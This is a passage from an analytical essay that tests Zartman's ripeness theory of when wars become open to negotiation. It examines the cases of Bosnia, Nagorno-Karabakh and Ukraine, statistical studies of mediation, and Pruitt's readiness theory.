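When Mooradian and Druckman chose their period of heavy combat, they also knew that a ceasefire had followed it. Someone watching the violence increase in the summer of 1993 could not have known whether it would exhaust the two sides or make them more determined to fight. About 10,000 people had already died by the end of 1992, the year full-scale war began, without a lasting ceasefire. The study does not identify a level of pain at which a forecaster should have expected a ceasefire.

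The ceasefire did not lead to peace either. In *The Failure of The Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict Resolution*, Boban and Blažević describe a quarter-century of international mediation that never produced a final settlement. If the heavy fighting did create a hurting stalemate, the stalemate was enough to stop the war but not to settle the dispute.

### Bosnia and the problem of outside coercion

In the Bosnian case, a statesman judged ripeness before the event. The US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade in June 1991, a few days before Slovenia and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia, and looked for a ripe moment for mediation but found none. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this a crucial misreading.

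By Zartman's definition, Baker was probably right. Large-scale fighting had not started, so the leaders of the Yugoslav republics had no painful deadlock to escape. Holbrooke judged the decision after a war that had killed about 100,000 people, when the harm done by waiting was plain. But Baker's judgement could also be partly self-fulfilling. If a government stays out of a conflict because it judges the moment unripe, its mediators cannot succeed, and the absence of a settlement looks like confirmation. Richard Haass, a former American diplomat who helped to popularize the idea of ripeness, insisted that it was a guide to action, not an excuse for waiting. Governments can still use it as an excuse, and nobody can find out afterwards what an early attempt would have achieved.

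The end of the war raises a more serious problem for the theory. Bosnian Serb forces captured about 70 per cent of the country within weeks of the war starting in 1992, and they rejected one peace plan after another. In March 1994 the United States brokered an alliance between Bosnia's Muslims and Croats, which allowed military aid to reach them, and NATO gradually increased its bombing of Serb targets. On 29 August 1995 the Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to let Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, negotiate for them. By September the alliance held more than half the country. In November the three sides accepted a settlement in Dayton, Ohio, that gave the Serbs 49 per cent of the territory.

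The Serbs had good reason to think they were losing, and the Muslims and Croats had good reason to think they were winning. According to the State Department's internal history of the negotiations, the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, believed he was close to another military success. A senior Croatian official later recalled that Serb forces had been panicking and that his side could have taken Banja Luka, the largest Serb-held city. In October Holbrooke warned Izetbegović that the United States would not act as his air force, and that by fighting on he would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny". During the last week at Dayton, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Izetbegović that President Clinton would not assist his government if it blocked a reasonable settlement, and Izetbegović then signed reluctantly.

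Some scholars of mediation conclude that the Muslim-Croat side was neither stalemated nor hurting when it signed. Saying it was not hurting goes too far, since Sarajevo had just endured more than three years of siege. The claim that it was not stalemated is stronger, even if the Croatian official was boasting, because Washington had to threaten Izetbegović before he would settle.

Defenders of the theory can reply that outside coercion may take the place of a stalemate. If a powerful mediator convinces each side that it will not be allowed to win, neither can win by escalating, whatever the military balance. This reply fits the role Zartman gives to mediators, and it describes the events of October and November 1995 fairly well.

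But this reply makes the theory much less useful for prediction, because the deadlock then depends on the intentions of an outside government rather than on the conflict itself. A forecaster in the summer of 1995 would have had to predict how hard Washington would press its own ally. Coercion had produced very different results earlier in the same war. Economic sanctions on Yugoslavia failed to win Bosnian Serb agreement to a peace plan in 1993. In July 1995, as Western pressure shifted the military balance against them, Serb forces seized Srebrenica and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men. Only the last round of pressure was followed by a settlement, and it is easy to call that round "ripening" because of how it ended. The reply is even less helpful for AI, because no outside power could coerce both the United States and China.

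Bosnia can also be made to fit the theory by using one of the other definitions of a ripe moment that Amer quotes from Zartman's 1989 book, a point "where the 'ins' start to slip and the 'outs' start to surge". This describes the autumn of 1995 better than a stalemate does. But if either a deadlock or a shift in the balance of power can make a conflict ripe, an analyst looking back at almost any war will be able to find one or the other shortly before the talks.

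### Ukraine as a test in real time

Since the first weeks of the war between Russia and Ukraine, commentators have publicly judged whether it was ripe for negotiation. Their judgements are not a representative sample of expert opinion, but they were made before anyone knew the outcome.

Early assessments of whether the war in Ukraine was ripe for negotiation were mostly pessimistic. In *From War of Choice to War of Perseverance* (Project Syndicate, March 2022), Haass considered three sources of pressure on Vladimir Putin that could make the war riper, and thought none was likely to make him negotiate seriously. On 29 April, a commentary from The OWP, a peace organization, applied Zartman's theory by name. It argued that both sides were hurting but the military situation was changing too quickly for a stalemate, and that many more people might have to die before there was any hope of a settlement.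 Putin had reportedly told the Italian prime minister that conditions for a ceasefire were "not yet ripe".

These judgements were right about a settlement, but Russia and Ukraine had already held six rounds of talks between late February and the end of March 2022. The talks began within days of the invasion, before either side could have perceived a stalemate. A defender of the theory has to say that the talks were not serious or accept that they count against the theory.

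The first clear claim that the war was ripe seems to date from the autumn of 2022, after Ukraine had recaptured territory in the south and east. Progressive Hub's *The Time to Negotiate Peace in Ukraine Is Now* called the situation a mutually hurting stalemate in Zartman's sense, because neither side had a realistic hope of defeating the other. It also dismissed Ukrainian claims of approaching victory as "wildly overblown". But if the Ukrainian government believed those claims, the conflict was unripe even if the claims were unrealistic. More than two years passed before Russia and Ukraine resumed direct peace talks.

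Malyarenko and Wolff (2024) were more careful. They wrote in January 2024 that one could argue the time was ripe, since neither side had made decisive gains in over a year, but they thought the prospects for negotiations were bleak because each side could probably find the resources to keep fighting. Vansu and Suhail (2025), in *From Stalemate to Stability*, also judged the war "not yet fully" ripe. They thought Russia still hoped for territory and Ukraine still relied on Western support.

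The disagreement was sharpest the following winter. In December 2025, *The Time to End the War in Ukraine Is Now* argued that the skeptics were wrong and that the time was ripe for a resolution "in the coming months". In February, *Signs of an Imminent End to the Ukraine War Are Deceptive* (Stanovaya, 2026) predicted that the war would not end while Russia's leaders feared that the West intended to inflict a strategic defeat on them. A few days later, Wired-Gov's *Russia’s Aggression in Ukraine Will Persist Through 2026* (2026) treated a mutually hurting stalemate as something Ukraine had yet to bring about, and said that stopping the fighting was more dangerous for both governments than continuing it.

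The pessimists were right again. *The Time Is Ripe for Russia-Ukraine Peace Talks* (Graham, 2026) reports that talks between Washington and Moscow broke off that February after the United States went to war with Iran, which no analysis of the front line in Ukraine could have foreseen. The article, from July, shows how loosely people use the word "ripe". It describes a stalled Russian advance, gasoline shortages and a looming budget crisis, all objective signs of a hurting stalemate. But it also reports that Putin had just expanded his territorial demands and that nothing in Russian statements suggested an interest in good-faith negotiations. Despite its title, the article describes a conflict that is unripe by Zartman's definition.

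In September, Freedman (2026), in *Can Putin be persuaded he is not winning?*, clearly distinguished between suffering in a war and believing it cannot be won. Both countries were "hurting every day", but Putin had not yet accepted that he could not win, and Ukraine's strategy was to make him recognize it.

The record is mildly encouraging for the theory. The people who declared the war ripe mostly relied on the front line and the war's toll, while those who asked what the leaders believed tended to reach the right answer. But the pessimists' success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the war continued throughout. Someone who knew nothing about ripeness could have predicted every few months that the war would go on and been right every time. To show that the theory adds something, its users would have to identify when that simple rule stops working.

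Birdi and Driedger (2026), in *Ripeness Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, find the theory useful for explaining why two governments that both say they want peace keep fighting, but ill-suited to predicting exactly when they will negotiate. They also reverse Zartman's central claim, arguing that ripeness is probably sufficient for a settlement but not necessary, since many wars end in negotiations between a stronger side and a weaker one. If they are right, a forecaster can't rule out talks merely because one side still expects to win.

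The negotiations of late 2026 may test this. Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian delegate, said afterwards that they could reach a resolution before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *The Russia-Ukraine war's dangerous divergence*, reported talk of a deal by January and American claims that Russia had accepted a form of security guarantee for Ukraine. The fighting was escalating at the same time, and Croucher suggests that this may be connected to the talks, since each side has more reason to improve its position when a settlement seems near. If so, rising violence can mean either that a conflict is unripe or that it is close to ending.

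Some of the pressure for a deal was political rather than military. Volodymyr Zelensky said that the Americans wanted an agreement before a new Congress took office in January. By early December, after a meeting with Ukrainian and American officials, the European Commission said it was "fully prepared" for talks with Russia (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Then, on 7 December, the Kremlin said that it had no plans for another three-way round before the end of the year. The November round had produced a large exchange of prisoners but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026).

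Supporters of ripeness theory could still make this a proper test by stating now whether they regard the Abu Dhabi talks as serious and whether they think Putin believes he is in a stalemate. If they say that the talks are serious and that Putin does not believe he is in a stalemate, the talks are a counterexample to the theory even if no agreement is reached.

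## Statistical tests of ripeness before talks begin

Unlike most case studies, statistical studies include periods when nobody negotiated, so they can show whether talks are more common after some kinds of fighting than at other times. Researchers need a measure of ripeness they can calculate before talks start, and they usually base it on the fighting. Their results therefore bear on the objective side of a stalemate, which Zartman treats as evidence of ripeness rather than as ripeness itself.

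Most of these studies look for patterns within a single set of data. A researcher who tries several measures on the same data and keeps the best one will usually find some pattern, even if it is partly a coincidence. Out-of-sample prediction is a harder test, and closer to what a forecaster has to do, because the researcher chooses a model using some cases and then applies it to others.

### Four conflicts, month by month

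Schrodt and colleagues made the most direct attempt to quantify ripeness. They compiled monthly records of four conflicts: Israel and the Palestinians (236 months, ending in December 1998), Israel and Lebanon (284 months), the former Yugoslavia (154 months), and the wars in Liberia and Sierra Leone and violence in Nigeria (157 months). A computer program read the opening lines of news reports, first from Reuters and later from Agence France-Presse, and recorded who had done what to whom. Political scientists call such records event data.

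The program sorted each event into a category, such as threatening an attack, providing aid or engaging in negotiation, and the researchers added up the events for each month. They did not weight events by importance, so a hunger strike and an artillery attack each count as one event of "material conflict". Their measure of negotiation includes offers to mediate and demands for a meeting as well as actual meetings, and much of what it counts would not qualify as serious talks under Walter's rules.

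The researchers then calculated cross-correlations, comparing the amount of negotiation in each month with the amount of conflict a fixed number of months earlier or later. For example, if months with a lot of negotiation tend to come five months after months with a lot of conflict, the correlation at that interval is positive, and if they tend to come five months after quiet months, it is negative. The researchers repeated this for every interval from 20 months before the negotiation to 20 months after. They reasoned that if a hurting stalemate leads to talks, and the talks relieve it, the correlation should be positive before negotiation and negative some time afterward.

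### High violence and rising violence

The first test used six measures of the level of conflict in the Israeli-Palestinian case, including the number of violent events that month and the total, highest and lowest monthly counts over six months. All six were strongly correlated with negotiation, and usually more strongly before it than after. This fits the idea that talks follow violent periods, though some correlation is unsurprising because ceasefire talks seldom happen without fighting. The expected fall after negotiation did not appear, and the correlations stayed positive for the whole 20 months. The patterns were similar in Israel and Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia, but very weak in West Africa.

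Schrodt and colleagues then turned from the amount of conflict to the change in it. They added up the conflict events of the latest six months and subtracted the total for an earlier six-month period:

change at month t = (events in months t−5 to t) − (events in months t−k−5 to t−k)

Here k is the number of months from one period to the other. They tried values from 2 to 10 and used 8 to compare the four conflicts.

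Suppose a war produces 10, 12, 8, 10, 11 and 9 conflict events from January to June, a total of 60. From September to the following February, the monthly counts are 20, 22, 25, 24, 26 and 23, a total of 140. With k set at 8, the measure for February is 140 − 60, or +80. July and August fall between the two periods and do not count. A large positive number means the conflict has escalated, and a large negative one means it has subsided.

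This measure came much closer to the expected pattern, but the timing varied a great deal.

| Conflict | When the rise in conflict was most strongly linked to talks | When conflict had clearly fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Israel-Palestine | About 12 to 14 months before talks | About 12 to 16 months after |
| Israel-Lebanon | At the time of the talks | 8 to 12 months after |
| Former Yugoslavia | At about the time of the talks | 8 to 12 months after |
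| West Africa | After the talks | 8 to 12 months after |

In West Africa, then, negotiation tended to come before escalation. Schrodt and colleagues note that an earlier dissertation, using different data, also found that international intervention there increased conflict in the short term.

These lead times are of little use to a forecaster. Someone who saw a conflict escalate would not know whether to expect talks immediately or in a year, or whether the escalation had followed earlier talks. The correlations were also modest. In the chart for Israel and the Palestinians, none is larger than about 0.3 in either direction, so changes in conflict account for less than a tenth of the variation in negotiation.

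A more basic problem is that the measure does not detect a stalemate. If the imaginary war above continued at its February level of violence for another eight months, the two six-month totals would be almost equal (138 and 140) and the measure would fall to about zero. Yet a long, bloody deadlock with no change in prospect is what Zartman means by a plateau. Schrodt and colleagues call their measure an indicator of a hurting stalemate, but it indicates escalation, which is closer to what Zartman calls the precipice. Measures based on the level of violence would register a plateau, but they did not show the expected fall.

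The apparent delay of 8 to 12 months before conflict fell may also result partly from how the measure is calculated. Suppose a region has 10 conflict events a month, except for one half-year when it has 20 a month, and diplomats meet at the end of that half-year. When they meet, the measure is 120 − 60 = +60. Eight months later, it is 60 − 120 = −60. Violence has only returned to normal, and the figures would be the same even if the meeting had achieved nothing. When talks coincide with a temporary surge in violence, a measure that looks back eight months will tend to reach its lowest point about eight months after the talks.

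### News coverage and the choice of eight months

Schrodt and colleagues call their results a "mixed success" and acknowledge the weaknesses. As a check, they applied the same formula to cooperative events. If negotiation was resolving these conflicts, cooperation should have increased afterward while conflict declined, but both measures fell. In three of the four cases, the correlations for cooperation looked much like those for conflict throughout.

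They suspect the cause is media fatigue, in which international journalists lose interest in a place once the killing stops. Cooperation may well continue or grow, but fewer reporters are there to write about it. The monthly number of conflict events correlated closely with the total number of events reported (0.69 to 0.88 across the cases), though partly because the total includes the conflict events. Media fatigue could also exaggerate the fall in conflict after talks. The Israeli-Palestinian series stops in 1998 because the data jumped when the researchers switched from Reuters to Agence France-Presse, so it leaves out the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000.

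The choice of measures was exploratory. The researchers tried out their indicators mainly on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which turned out to behave differently from the others, and they concede this was "possibly a mistake". They chose the eight-month interval partly because the journalist Robert Kaplan had said in a talk at their university that diplomacy takes about eight months to work. A ten-month interval gave stronger correlations, and they did not try longer ones.

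Violent months tend to follow violent months, so two unrelated series can easily appear to move together. For the Israeli-Palestinian data, the usual formula counts any correlation above about 0.13 as significant. The researchers simulated unrelated series with the same month-to-month persistence and found that the threshold should be between 0.20 and 0.22 for those data, and nearly 0.30 for the former Yugoslavia. They advise readers to treat the correlations as mainly descriptive.

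An earlier paper by two of the same researchers suggests that who mediates also matters. According to the summary in Parus Analytics' *Mediation Papers*, the United Nations, European states and the United States all mediated in response to rising conflict in the former Yugoslavia. But UN mediation was associated with more conflict, American mediation with more cooperation, and European mediation with no change. A measure based only on the fighting between the parties would miss this difference.

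### Early, late and lopsided

Other researchers have used larger samples and asked when mediation works. Regan and Stam's *In the nick of time* (2000) measured how long disputes between states lasted after 1945. Mediation had the best chance of shortening a dispute if it came soon after the dispute began. Mediation after this early period was associated with longer disputes, but mediation much later was again associated with shorter ones.

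The second half of this curve fits ripeness theory, since Zartman expects most conflicts to ripen late. The early successes are harder to explain, because a new dispute has seldom had time to become a painful deadlock. Zartman is pessimistic about preventive diplomacy for the same reason. Perhaps mediators step in early when a dispute looks easy to settle. A dispute's duration is also a poor measure of ripeness, since a dispute can last for decades without hurting anyone much.

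*Moments of Opportunity* (Greig, 2001) tested ripeness among enduring rivals, pairs of states that have clashed repeatedly over many years. The United States and China resemble such rivals more than they resemble the two sides in a civil war. Greig found that the factors that promoted immediate success in mediation differed significantly from those that promoted longer-term improvement in the relationship. A later study of enduring rivals, *Stepping Into the Fray* (Greig, 2005), found that the conditions scholars associate with successful mediation also differed from those that led to mediation in the first place. *Moments mûrs pour résoudre un conflit*, a French article on ripeness, lists Greig among several scholars who think others have overrated the hurting stalemate as a reason mediation begins.

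These results support Zartman's distinction between the start of talks and their success, but they make the idea of a single ripe moment harder to defend. Different conditions may lead rivals to start talks, help them reach an agreement, and make that agreement last.

The evidence most troubling for the theory, at least for wars between states, comes from the political scientist Eric Min. For the dissertation *Negotiation in war*, Min collected daily data on 1,700 battles and 10,000 diplomatic acts in interstate wars since 1816. Before 1945, talks were rare but tended to end wars quickly, since asking for them was a damaging sign of weakness. *Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020) shows that talks have been more frequent in wars since 1945 but are a much weaker sign that the war is about to end.

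In a talk also titled *Negotiation in War*, Min reported that negotiations in wars since 1945 tend to follow lopsided battles, rather than the stalemates ripeness theory would suggest. The losing side often uses the talks to gain time and regroup, and the state that was attacked tends to fight more successfully afterward. Min's book *Words of War* (2025) adds that strong outside pressure makes negotiations more likely. When such pressure coincides with indecisive fighting, the talks are likely to be insincere and may prolong the war.

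A defender of Zartman can accept much of this by treating the losing side's talks as insincere. The finding about indecisive fighting is harder to reconcile with his theory, because a deadlock is supposed to make negotiators more willing to compromise. *Painful Words* (Min, 2022), a study of transcripts of the Korean War negotiations, argues that negotiators are obstinate during hard, inconclusive fighting because they want to show resolve. Those negotiators may not yet have believed that they were in a stalemate, but data on battles cannot show whether they did.

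### Predicting wars the model has not seen

Unlike the studies described so far, *Will We See Helping Hands?* (Clayton and Gleditsch, 2014) tested its measures on new cases. Clayton and Gleditsch believed they were the first to do this for mediation in civil wars. They fitted a statistical model to conflicts between 1946 and 1992, then used it to predict which conflicts would be mediated in each year from 1993 to 2003. The model used only information an observer could have had before mediation began, such as whether the war was over territory, how strong the rebels were, and whether anyone had mediated the year before.

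To show that an observer could have had this information, they coded the Syrian civil war while it was still going on. The model gave an 11 per cent chance of mediation in 2011, the war's first year. Kofi Annan began mediating for the United Nations in March 2012.

In the later period, the model was right about 350 of 417 conflict-years, or 84 per cent. Predicting "no mediation" every time would have been right for 303 of them, or 73 per cent, so the model improved on that baseline by 11 percentage points. It identified 63 of the 114 conflict-years in which mediation took place and gave 16 false alarms. It did this even though mediation had become much more common, rising from about one conflict-year in ten in the earlier period to more than one in four.

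Ripeness contributed very little to this gain. Clayton and Gleditsch scored how well the model told years with mediation from years without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.849. They then removed each variable in turn to see how much worse the model became.

| Variable removed | Score without it |
|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0.849 |
| Whether the war was over territory | 0.815 |
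| Whether the state faced another rebellion at the same time | 0.815 |
| Rebel strength relative to the government | 0.843 |
| Length of the conflict | 0.847 |
| Mediation in the previous year | 0.852 |
| More than 1,000 deaths in the year | 0.856 |

The model predicted slightly better without the number of deaths, the variable closest to pain. Rebel strength, the closest to a deadlock, improved the predictions only a little. When Clayton and Gleditsch repeated the test on many random divisions of the data, every variable helped on average, so the death count's negative effect may be peculiar to one decade. But most of the predictive power came from the type of war and the number of rebellions, neither of which is part of Zartman's definition of ripeness.

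The model was worse at predicting whether mediation would produce a settlement. It correctly predicted the outcome in 345 of 409 conflict-years, while always predicting "no settlement" would have been correct in 348. Clayton and Gleditsch think the outcome depends largely on things nobody can observe beforehand, such as the parties' real intentions and the mediator's skill. They also point out that their test was not a true forecast, because they gave the model each year's actual conditions, which a forecaster would have had to predict.

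### Pain combined with deadlock

The death count may have failed because it measured pain but not whether either side could win. One study, Ruhe's *Anticipating mediated talks* (2015), tested pain and deadlock together in low-intensity African conflicts between 1993 and 2004, using data for periods shorter than a year. Ruhe argued that heavier fighting should make mediation more likely only when neither side is likely to win. A side that expects to win will see heavy fighting as harm it is doing to its opponent.

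Nobody can observe the chance of victory directly, so Ruhe used the distance between the fighting and the national capital as a proxy. Weak rebels usually have to fight in remote areas, while strong ones can threaten the capital. In *What Are the Prospects of Preventive Diplomacy?*, Ruhe finds that mediation was more likely when fighting was heavier near the capital and less likely when it was heavier far away. When the fighting was in the capital, its intensity made no difference. Ruhe suggests that rebels who reach the capital expect to overthrow the government and have little reason to talk.

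Ruhe's study is the best statistical support for ripeness theory, because it found that the same amount of violence had different effects depending on whether either side could expect to win. Ruhe reports that the model predicted the start of mediation with high accuracy. But the study covers early mediation in small wars, and a side can accept a mediator without negotiating seriously. Ruhe also warns that correlation is not causation and that governments do not decide whether to talk by measuring how far away the fighting is.

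A more recent study, *Forecasting Peace Agreement Content* (Dankenbring and Ruhe 2026), tried to predict what warring parties would agree to, from simple prisoner exchanges to political reform. It used 543 observations from 1990 to 2021, each covering one pair of opponents over three months, with 380 for building the models and 163 for testing them. In wars over control of the government, the parties made the most far-reaching agreements when the fighting was at a middling distance from the capital, where neither side was clearly winning. This is roughly what ripeness theory would predict. However, the study also shows that other information can easily replace the location of the fighting in these forecasts.

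A very simple model based on the location of the fighting scored 0.754 on the same scale that Clayton and Gleditsch used. Adding location to a model that already used background information, such as the type of government and the number of rebel groups, did not improve its score. More flexible machine-learning models were hardly any better. The location of the fighting therefore provided useful information about the deal, but it added almost nothing to the basic facts of the war.

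The design also limits the study's use for forecasting. It includes only periods in which the parties signed something, so it cannot show when talks begin. Dankenbring and Ruhe also divided the observations at random, so the models could be trained on one stage of a peace process and tested on another stage of the same process, which is easier to predict than a new process.

### Whether any measure has beaten a base rate

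Clayton and Gleditsch's model predicted mediation better than a simple base rate, but its best predictors had little to do with ripeness. Ruhe's measure is closer to Zartman's theory, but high accuracy alone does not show that it beats a base rate, because where mediation is rare, a forecaster can be highly accurate by always predicting "no mediation". Clayton and Gleditsch's model was right 92 per cent of the time in the older data used to build it, but always predicting "no mediation" would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

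The hardest part is predicting when talks will begin. Min notes that two-thirds of interstate conflicts in the past two centuries ended in a negotiated agreement, so anyone who predicts that a war will eventually end in negotiation will usually be right, even without a theory. Ripeness theory is meant to help identify the moment. Clayton and Gleditsch correctly predicted no mediation in many long wars that never had any, but they doubt that yearly data on slow-changing conditions can show when a conflict like the one in Northern Ireland will turn toward dialogue. Researchers who forecast outbreaks of violence have the same difficulty. Mueller and Rauh (2016) found that most known causes of conflict predict where it will occur but are little help in predicting when. They predicted timing better when they tracked changes in the topics of newspaper articles.

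Forecasters have put much more effort into predicting violence than into predicting talks. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes an early-warning system that used event data to make monthly forecasts for 29 countries, up to three months ahead. The system covered rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, and domestic and international crises, but not negotiations. Dankenbring and Ruhe knew of only five earlier studies that had tried to predict any aspect of how wars end. Two of those, one by Clayton and Gleditsch and one by Ruhe, predicted the start of mediation.

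No ripeness measure appears to have predicted the start of serious talks better than a base rate. Researchers could test this properly on civil wars, since they have already recorded the dates of peace talks between governments and rebels worldwide from 1975 to 2013, including unmediated talks.

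## Evidence about what leaders perceive

Zartman defines a stalemate by what leaders believe rather than by the fighting. The statistical studies count battles and deaths partly because nobody keeps a comparable record of those beliefs.

This belief is unusually hard to establish because it concerns the future. Zartman sums it up as "It can't go on like this". A leader has to conclude that no available escalation would break the deadlock, and a new ally or a good month at the front can undo that conclusion. The way out adds another difficulty, because each side must judge what the other believes. Zartman still considers the way out easier to identify, because leaders often indicate whether they think they can make a deal.

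### Concealment, factions and new leaders

Leaders have good reasons to hide what an analyst needs to know. A government that admits it cannot win encourages its opponent to hold out for more, and one that admits to talking with the enemy may lose its own supporters.

Laurie Nathan was a member of the African Union team that mediated between the Sudanese government and rebels from Darfur in 2005 and 2006. Nathan recounts in *The Intelligence Requirement of International Mediation* (2013) that the mediators met every few days and worried constantly about whether the conflict was ripe. The parties repeated their demands, traded accusations and put more effort into bargaining with the mediators than with each other. The rebels may have expected international pressure to weaken the government, the government may have thought it could win with little effort by using militias, or each side may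 have wanted a settlement and been waiting for the other to make the first large concession. The parties' behavior fitted all three explanations, which imply different conclusions about whether the conflict was ripe. The mediators never found out which was right, and they could not regularly obtain even the intelligence reports of the African Union's own peacekeepers in Darfur.

People on the same side may also hold different beliefs. Nathan draws on Stedman's study of the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, to describe such divisions during the final peace talks at Lancaster House in London. Ian Smith, the former prime minister, opposed any settlement on ideological grounds, while the white government's military and intelligence chiefs knew that the liberation movements would eventually win. Among the rebels, Robert Mugabe believed in a military victory, but his senior commanders feared that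 Mozambique was about to withdraw its support and preferred to win through negotiation. An analyst who considered only Smith's and Mugabe's views would have judged the war unripe.

Stedman concluded that the military's perception of a stalemate matters most. That may be a useful rule for civil wars, but he based it on a single war whose outcome he knew. Rhodesia's military chiefs also don't fit Zartman's definition neatly, because they expected defeat rather than deadlock.

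A new leader can change how a side sees a conflict even if the military situation stays the same. Gunter (2011), in *The Combined Ripeness Model*, cites Israel, where Yitzhak Rabin replaced the hard-liner Yitzhak Shamir after the 1992 election and signed the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians the following year. A forecaster may know when an election is due but still has to guess who will win and what the winner will come to believe. Stedman also found that leaders may fear their domestic rivals more than the enemy. In that case, the catastrophe that makes them negotiate has little to do with the fighting.

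### Pain that strengthens resolve

Leaders who clearly feel the pain of a conflict may still respond by fighting harder, even if they are not the "true believers" Zartman describes. Pressure tends to worsen each side's image of the other, which makes resistance seem more justified. Some political and religious cultures also honor people for holding out.

Zartman's main examples are Iran during the hostage crisis and Iraq during the Gulf War of 1991. American officials assumed that enough pressure would make holding the hostages too painful. On the interpretation Zartman favors, Iran's leaders wanted contrition from the United States and saw pressure as its opposite, so they would not settle while the pressure lasted. In Iraq, each increase in pressure raised the amount of pain the government was prepared to bear. If the pain a government will bear rises along with the pain it suffers, someone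 who measures only the suffering cannot tell whether the government is moving toward negotiation or away from it.

Neither example is conclusive. The older explanation of the hostage crisis is that, until after the 1980 parliamentary election, Iran's leaders gained more from holding the hostages than from releasing them. That explanation requires no special attitude to pain. Zartman acknowledges that Washington did not want to negotiate in the Gulf War either, so Iraq's refusal is weak evidence. He also expects true believers to negotiate eventually, because they "must eat too", but he cannot say how long that will take.

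Ordinary calculation can produce the same resistance. Gunter describes the political scientist Christopher Mitchell's model of entrapment, in which leaders come to treat their losses as an investment that only victory can redeem. They first pursue their goals, then justify committing more resources, then try to hurt the enemy more than themselves, and finally run short of resources and look for a settlement. They turn toward a settlement when they stop trying to justify the resources they have used and start trying to save what is left. An outsider may not notice this change, because a leader can give the same speech about sacrifice before and after it.

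### Pruitt's readiness theory

Dean Pruitt's readiness theory deals with several of these problems by treating readiness as a matter of degree and assessing each party separately, whereas Zartman treats ripeness as a yes-or-no condition of both parties together.

Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, defines readiness by its effect, in that a party with more of it is more likely to propose or accept negotiation. One source of readiness is motivation to end the conflict, which grows when a party sees that it is not winning and grows further when it sees that it is losing. Motivation also depends on whether the harm or risks have become intolerable. Another source is optimism about reaching an agreement that both sides can accept and that will bind the opponent. Without some optimism, even a desperate party may stay away from negotiations, because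 the enemy could exploit its concessions and its own supporters could call them treason.

Pressure from powerful third parties is another source of readiness. Pruitt originally treated optimism as necessary. He now makes an exception for overwhelming outside pressure, after the political scientist Amira Schiff pointed out that such pressure had forced pessimistic parties into talks.

A high level of motivation can make up for a low level of optimism, and the reverse. Gunter illustrates this with a formula in which a party is ready to negotiate when

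motivation × optimism reaches a threshold, S.

Suppose S is 21. If a government has a motivation of 3 and an optimism of 7, and a rebel group has a motivation of 7 and an optimism of 3, both are ready. The government is hardly suffering but sees the chance of a good deal, while the rebels are desperate but doubtful. This conflict would be unripe by Zartman's definition, because only one side is in a hurting stalemate. Pruitt thinks such cases occur, and cites the Paris talks that ended the American war in Vietnam. The United States was in a painful deadlock, while North Vietnam saw an attractive opportunity.

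Multiplying the two numbers preserves the idea that both are needed, because a party with no optimism scores zero however much it is suffering. But the numbers are imaginary. Gunter says of the threshold of 21, "whatever that could mean", and nobody has a scale for measuring a government's optimism. A forecaster would also need that scale to be precise, because if the government's optimism were 6 instead of 7, its score would be 18 and it would not negotiate.

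Pruitt accounts for factions with the "central coalition", the people and groups on both sides who are ready to negotiate. They must agree to try to settle the issues, but they can disagree about the issues themselves. In the 2005 version of the theory, Pruitt considers a conflict riper the broader this coalition is. A narrow coalition contains only the doves on each side, and a broad one also includes moderates and many hawks. The coalition has to be broader when the extremists are better organized or armed.

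*Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) uses this idea to compare the Oslo talks with the Northern Ireland peace process. The Oslo negotiators reached an agreement in ten months but left out Hamas and other militants, who helped bring it down. In Northern Ireland, nine years of secret contacts helped draw most of the groups that could have wrecked a settlement into the formal talks. The Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the talks, was small enough to isolate. The Democratic Unionist Party also stayed out and later blocked part of the agreement, but it was not armed.

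This plausibly explains why one agreement lasted longer than the other. It is less helpful for explaining when talks begin, because the narrow coalition at Oslo was enough to start serious negotiations and sign an agreement. An analyst in 1993 would also have had to judge which excluded groups could wreck the agreement before any of them had tried.

Readiness theory repairs some faults in Zartman's definition by allowing for unequal pain, divided parties and commanders who expect to lose. But an analyst who uses it must estimate the beliefs of more people, and in finer detail, without any new way of observing them. Pruitt concedes that the theory is better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting future ones. Cantekin (2016), in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests using readiness theory to understand each party and then ripeness theory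 to examine the two together. This order is sensible, but the analyst would still need to know what both parties think.

### Studies of readiness in real conflicts

Pruitt applied readiness theory to Oslo, South Africa and Northern Ireland, building a chronology of each case from the available books and articles, plus three interviews for Northern Ireland. All three conflicts led to negotiated agreements, so Pruitt selected on the outcome. Pruitt had also developed the theory while analyzing Oslo, then used it to pick out the important events in the other two cases. This is a reasonable way to explore a theory, as Pruitt intended, but it is not an independent test.

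The most useful finding is that, in all three cases, optimism grew mainly through secret contacts between the two sides. At Oslo, Israeli academics met officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) five times over about four months before the Israeli government was confident enough to send diplomats. In South Africa, similar meetings between white academics and the African National Congress (ANC) continued for about three years before leading to formal negotiations. A second channel in each conflict carried much the same message, which made the first more believable. Because optimism comes partly from talking, a forecaster who waits for signs of it may not see them until the parties are already in contact.

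Schiff (2013) examined Aceh, where the Indonesian government and the separatist Free Aceh Movement signed an agreement in 2005 after 30 years of conflict. Both sides' motivation rose significantly before the negotiations. The government's optimism also rose moderately, but the rebels' optimism rose only once the talks were under way. A defender of the theory can say that the rebels' high motivation made up for their low optimism, or that they were already optimistic enough. Without a scale for motivation and optimism, nobody can show that either answer is wrong, and Schiff ends with questions about the theory's scientific status.

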